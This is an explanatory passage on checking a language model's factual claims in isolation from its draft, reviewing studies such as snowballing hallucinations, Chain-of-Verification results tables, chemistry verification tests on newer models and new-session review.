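Asking in the direction that has only one answer, such as who wrote a novel, is usually better. But the draft may have come from that same question, and then the check only repeats it. When both directions have several answers, as with actors and films, adding details such as the year and the rest of the cast may narrow the question to one answer. Those details have to come from outside the claim or from facts the checker has already tested, because a false detail can lead the model to a different film even when the claim is true.

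## Checking one claim at a time, away from the draft

We learn little from a reverse check if the model can read the answer in its own draft. Other checks have the same weakness when they follow the draft in the same conversation, because text that repeats or defends a false claim is often a likely continuation of it.

### Defending a mistake

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether any US senator from New Hampshire had studied at the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale. In a new session, they asked whether Hale had studied there, and GPT-4 answered that he had gone to Bowdoin College. They call the claim about Hale a snowballed hallucination, because the model made it in support of an earlier mistake but contradicted it when asked separately.

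The test had 500 such questions, and the right answer was always no. GPT-4 got 435 wrong, and in a new session it rejected its own supporting claim in 323 of those cases, or 74 per cent. ChatGPT rejected 98 of 153, or 64 per cent. GPT-4 averaged 87 per cent over three tests, but the other two didn't test memory. They asked whether a number was prime and whether a list of flights connected two cities, so the model could calculate the answer or read it in the prompt.

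Nearly all the replies began with "yes" or "no", before the model had written any senator's name. To be right at that point, it would have to search through a state's senators without writing anything, whereas the later question about Hale needs only one fact. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the senator questions, neither model got any wrong. Thinking first therefore prevented mistakes that a separate check would have caught only about three-quarters of the time.

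The experiment doesn't show how much the models gained from no longer seeing the draft. The question was also different in the new session, where it started from a senator's name instead of a state and a university. And because all the claims were false, a model that rejected everything would have scored 100 per cent. It would be better to ask the question about Hale both in the original conversation and in a new one, and to include true claims.

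*Self-Correction Bench*, which found the blind spot mentioned earlier, comes closer to this, because it changes only whether an error is in the model's own reply or in the user's message. But the researchers inserted most of the errors, which were in mathematics and logic, and models trained to reason showed little or no blind spot. Models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of their own mistakes, including factual ones, when these were moved to the user's message. The wrong answer was visible in both positions, so the test doesn't show what happens when the checker can't see it.

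### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, designed a method that can hide the draft from the checker. One model carries out all four steps:

1. It drafts an answer. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for politicians born in New York, for example, its list included Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump.
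2. It writes questions that would check the draft, such as where Hillary Clinton was born.
3. It answers these questions. In the example, it says that Clinton was born in Chicago.
4. It writes a final answer, using the draft and the results of the check.

The main experiments used Llama 65B, a base model from 2023, with a few worked examples in each prompt and no documents or search. The researchers compared four ways of carrying out the third step:

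| Variant | Where the model answers the questions | Sees the draft | Sees its other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | In the prompt where it writes them | Yes | Yes |
| Two-step | In one new prompt | No | Yes |
| Factored | In a new prompt for each question | No | No |
| Factor and revise | As in factored, then compares each answer with the draft in another prompt | Only when comparing | No |

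Even the factored variant passes on part of the draft. The question about Clinton's birthplace includes her name, which came from the draft, but leaves out the claim that she was born in New York. In the last step, the model sees the draft again, along with the answers. For biographies, the prompt says these answers come "from another source", although the same model wrote them. That wording may make the model more likely to correct its draft, but Dhuliawala and colleagues didn't test its effect separately.

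Two sets of questions asked for lists. One had 56 questions asking for people with a given profession who were born in a given city, and a harder set had 55 asking for members of Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. For both, the table gives precision, the share of listed items that are right. A third set had 418 questions with several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and when. For these, the table gives F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of the right answers that the model found.

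| Test | No check | Joint | Two-step | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace lists (precision) | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Category lists (precision) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Several short answers (F1) | 0.39 | 0.46 | – | 0.48 |

Hiding the draft helped in all three tests. But on the birthplace lists and the short answers, most of the improvement came from the joint variant, in which the model could still see its draft.

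The two-step and factored variants perform about equally well. On the birthplace lists, the reported averages work out to about 21 right names for each variant over all 56 questions, with about 38 wrong names for two-step and 44 for factored. A difference of six names is too small to show whether letting the model see its other answers helps or harms.

On the questions with short answers, recall rose from 0.38 to 0.46 with the factored variant. Removing wrong answers can't raise recall, so the model must have added right answers that its draft had missed. The verification questions may have helped it retrieve them, or writing more text before the final answer may have helped, as thinking does. Separating these explanations would have required a control in which the model wrote as much text without checking anything.

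### What the lists lost

The birthplace lists became more accurate partly because they became much shorter. Before the two-step check, a list had on average 0.59 right names and 2.95 wrong ones. Afterwards it had 0.38 right and 0.68 wrong, a net loss of 36 per cent of the right names and 77 per cent of the wrong ones. These figures are net because the last step writes a new list and could add names.

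The check is worthwhile for a draft this poor, because it removes about eleven wrong names for every right one. The ratio would be lower for a better draft. The table shows what the check would do to 100 names, assuming it keeps right and wrong names at the same rates as before.

| Right names in the draft | Right names lost | Wrong names removed | Precision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 6 | 64 | 36% |
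| 50 | 18 | 38 | 74% |
| 90 | 32 | 8 | 96% |

Once more than about 68 per cent of the names are right, the check removes more right names than wrong ones. These figures may not hold for better models, since a model that writes better drafts will probably also check them better. But they show that a check can raise precision and still make a list less useful, particularly to someone who wants a complete one. Even the original lists were far from complete, since each question had about 600 known right answers.

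### Why 17 and 70 per cent are not comparable

Dhuliawala and colleagues argue that models answer short, specific questions more accurately than long ones. They report that when Llama drafted lists of people by birthplace, only about 17 per cent of the names belonged on them, but that Llama correctly answered about 70 per cent of the verification questions about those people.

The 17 and 70 per cent figures measure different things, so the gap between them isn't a gain in accuracy. The first is the share of names in the draft that belong on the list, and the second is the share of birthplace questions answered correctly, most of which concern people who don't belong on it. If Llama lists Hillary Clinton under New York and then says that she was born in Chicago, her name lowers the first figure and the answer raises the second. A model could score 100 per cent on the questions while the draft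 it was checking was still only 17 per cent right.

The 70 per cent accuracy roughly predicts how the lists changed. If the model is equally accurate on right and wrong names, and the final list keeps a name only when the model gives the listed city as the birthplace, then 70 per cent of the right names should stay and at least 70 per cent of the wrong ones should go. More of the wrong names may go because a wrong answer can also remove them. If the model wrongly says that Clinton was born in Boston, she still comes off the New York list. The two-step check actually kept 64 per cent of the right names and removed 77 per cent of the wrong ones.

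On the same assumptions, a wrong name survived when the model gave the listed city again without seeing the draft. Its weights may contain a false link between the person and the city, which hiding the draft doesn't remove. ChatGPT also repeated mistakes without seeing its earlier answer. When the researchers reworded the question about New York politicians, it listed Clinton and Bloomberg again, even though it gave other birthplaces when asked about each of them separately.

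The check also reversed the direction of the question, from "Who was born in this city?" to "Where was this person born?" The second question is probably easier, because of the reversal curse and because it has only one right answer. The joint variant used these questions without hiding the draft, and it raised precision from 0.17 to 0.29. Hiding the draft added another 0.07 at most.

To isolate the effect of hiding the draft, researchers could start with a draft that already goes from person to city, such as a list of politicians with their birthplaces, and ask the same birthplace questions with and without the draft in view.

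### Biographies

The experiments on biographies are closer to that test. A biography starts from a person's name, and so do most questions that would check it, so the direction changes less. The researchers scored biographies with FactScore, the percentage of stated facts that another model, with documents to consult, judges to be supported. Multiplying this score by the average number of facts gives a rough count of supported and unsupported facts per biography:

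| Variant | FactScore | Facts | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor and revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The best variant's biographies had about half as many unsupported facts as the drafts, and only about 5 per cent fewer supported ones. This is a much better trade-off than on the lists.

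Hiding the draft raised the score by only 2.9 points over the joint variant. Comparing each answer with the draft in a separate prompt added another 7.7 points and also increased the number of supported facts. So the model often seems to have had the information it needed after the factored check but did not use it when writing the final biography.

When the researchers cut biographies by another model, Llama 2 70B Chat, to ten sentences, its score rose only from 41.3 to 42.7, so shorter biographies aren't automatically more accurate. The check helped with both common and rare facts. But for very rare facts, PerplexityAI, which searches for documents, still did better than any version of Chain-of-Verification, although its overall score was lower, at 61.6. This would be expected if Llama's weights lacked some of the rare facts.

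### Open questions and yes/no questions

A check can leave out the draft but still include its claim in the question. For example, "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" includes the claim, unlike "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" Dhuliawala and colleagues compared these two forms on the category lists and also tried a fixed yes/no question about whether an item answered the original question.

| Verification questions | Precision, joint | Precision, factored |
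|---|---|---|
| Fixed yes/no question | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Yes/no questions written by the model | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Open questions written by the model | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Open questions did better only when the model couldn't see the draft. This makes sense, because a model that can see the draft sees the claim however the question is worded. But the advantage of 0.03 comes from one test with short lists, so it may amount to only a few items.

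Agreement bias could explain it. ChatGPT correctly gave Fumio Kishida's date of birth as July 29, 1957, but also agreed when asked if it was July 27. It agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, but said in the next sentence that he was born in a Washington hospital. As with the senators, it had answered "yes" before recalling the relevant fact. Yes/no questions can also be harder when the model has to infer the answer from several facts.

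### Tests on newer models

Llama 65B is several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence of how much a current model gains from Chain-of-Verification. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) ran the method on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They asked the models for the formulas of compounds, the symmetry groups of crystals, and formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements). The table shows the percentage of definite answers that were wrong.

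| | Formulas | Symmetry groups | Formation energies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 21.7 | 5.8 | 31.3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 18.8 | 6.0 | 29.5 |

The 29.5 figure allows for a type of minus sign that the marking program misread. When the models criticised and revised their answers without separate verification questions, the results for formation energies got worse, because the models corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 right ones wrong.

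Part of the explanation may be that isolating the claim changed little here. The draft answer is a single value, and the original question already asks for that value given the compound's name, so a separate verification question is likely to be nearly the same. For the birthplace lists, the original question asked for people born in a place, while the verification question asked where a given person was born.

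Missing facts are another likely cause. The models made no mistakes with the formulas of well-known compounds but got 58 per cent of the most recent ones wrong. When Polat and colleagues collected eight answers to each question, the answers about rare formulas were usually wrong and different from one another. For formation energies, choosing one of the eight answers reduced the error rate from 31 to 21 per cent, so the models must have produced some right values that they didn't give the first time. The models may therefore have lacked many of the formulas but been able to recall some of the energies they first got wrong.

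Their equation for correction shows why finding an error is not enough:

error after = e(1 − dr) + (1 − e)fb.

Here e is the error rate before the check, d is the share of wrong answers the check flags, and r is the share of those that the model then corrects. Similarly, f is the share of right answers the check flags, and b is the share of those that the model then makes wrong. When a program checked formulas against a database and gave the model the correct value, d was 0.82 and r was 0.97. Without its small second term, the equation predicts that the error rate falls from 22 to 4.5 per cent. The observed rate was about 4 per cent.

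A warning without the correct value helped much less. For formation energies, Polat and colleagues also flagged answers when a model's repeated attempts disagreed. This raised the share of errors flagged from 19 to about 94 per cent but didn't improve the error rate. For Claude Sonnet 5, it also flagged 94 per cent of the right answers. Fewer than half of the flagged answers were right after the models tried again.

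These experiments tested specialised chemistry facts, so they don't rule out gains on lists of people or biographies. But they show that a method that doubled the precision of a weak model's lists can have almost no effect on much stronger models.

#### Starting a new session

A chatbot user can hide the conversation that led to a text by asking for a review in a new session. Song (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Cross-Context Review* (this is not the Song who led the trivia tests). The study placed five errors in each of 30 texts, which included code, technical documents and presentation scripts. The model reviewed each text in the session that produced it or in a new session that contained only the finished text.

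The new session had an F1 of 28.6 per cent for finding the errors, compared with 27.1 for a single review in the original session. The difference was not statistically significant. A second review in the original session scored 21.7, significantly below the new session. The paper's first version also reported that the new session clearly outperformed the single review, but Song withdrew that claim after finding large differences between runs and excluding one run whose records couldn't be verified.

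The model caught 48 per cent of factual errors in a new session and 50 per cent in the original session. This gives no sign that hiding the conversation helps a current model find factual errors in a text. But the study used inserted errors instead of the model's own, and the reviewer still saw the whole text at once, so the study did not test checking single claims in isolation.

### What a claim loses on its own

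"They formed in 1985" may be clear in a biography of Love and Money, but a checker that receives only this sentence can't tell which band it concerns. Even a name may not be enough if several people share it. The checker therefore also needs details that identify the band or person, and these usually come from the draft, where they may be wrong.

A number can lose its meaning in the same way. Polat and colleagues compared models' answers about band gaps, which affect how well a material conducts electricity, with values in a database. The comparison flagged 116 answers as wrong, but 107 of them were correct experimental values. The database contained calculated values, which are typically lower. A closed-book check could make the same mistake if the draft gives a measured value, the separate question doesn't specify which kind, and the model answers with a calculated one. The check would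 then report a contradiction between two correct answers.

A factored prompt also removes useful cues, because it leaves out the true parts of the surrounding text along with the false ones. Those true parts can help a model recall a fact, as in the Love and Money example. Without the other claims, the model can't notice when two of them conflict, such as a graduation date earlier than a date of birth. Song's results weakly suggest that losing context makes some errors harder to catch. The new session caught 13 per cent of errors that depended on context, compared with 18 per cent in the original session. But a new session that also received the original instructions caught only 9 per cent, so missing instructions don't explain the difference.

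One compromise is to hide only the claim in doubt. To check whether Bobby Paterson was the bassist, one could name the band and its other members and ask who played bass. This keeps some of the cues without suggesting Paterson's name, as long as the other names don't come from the unchecked draft.
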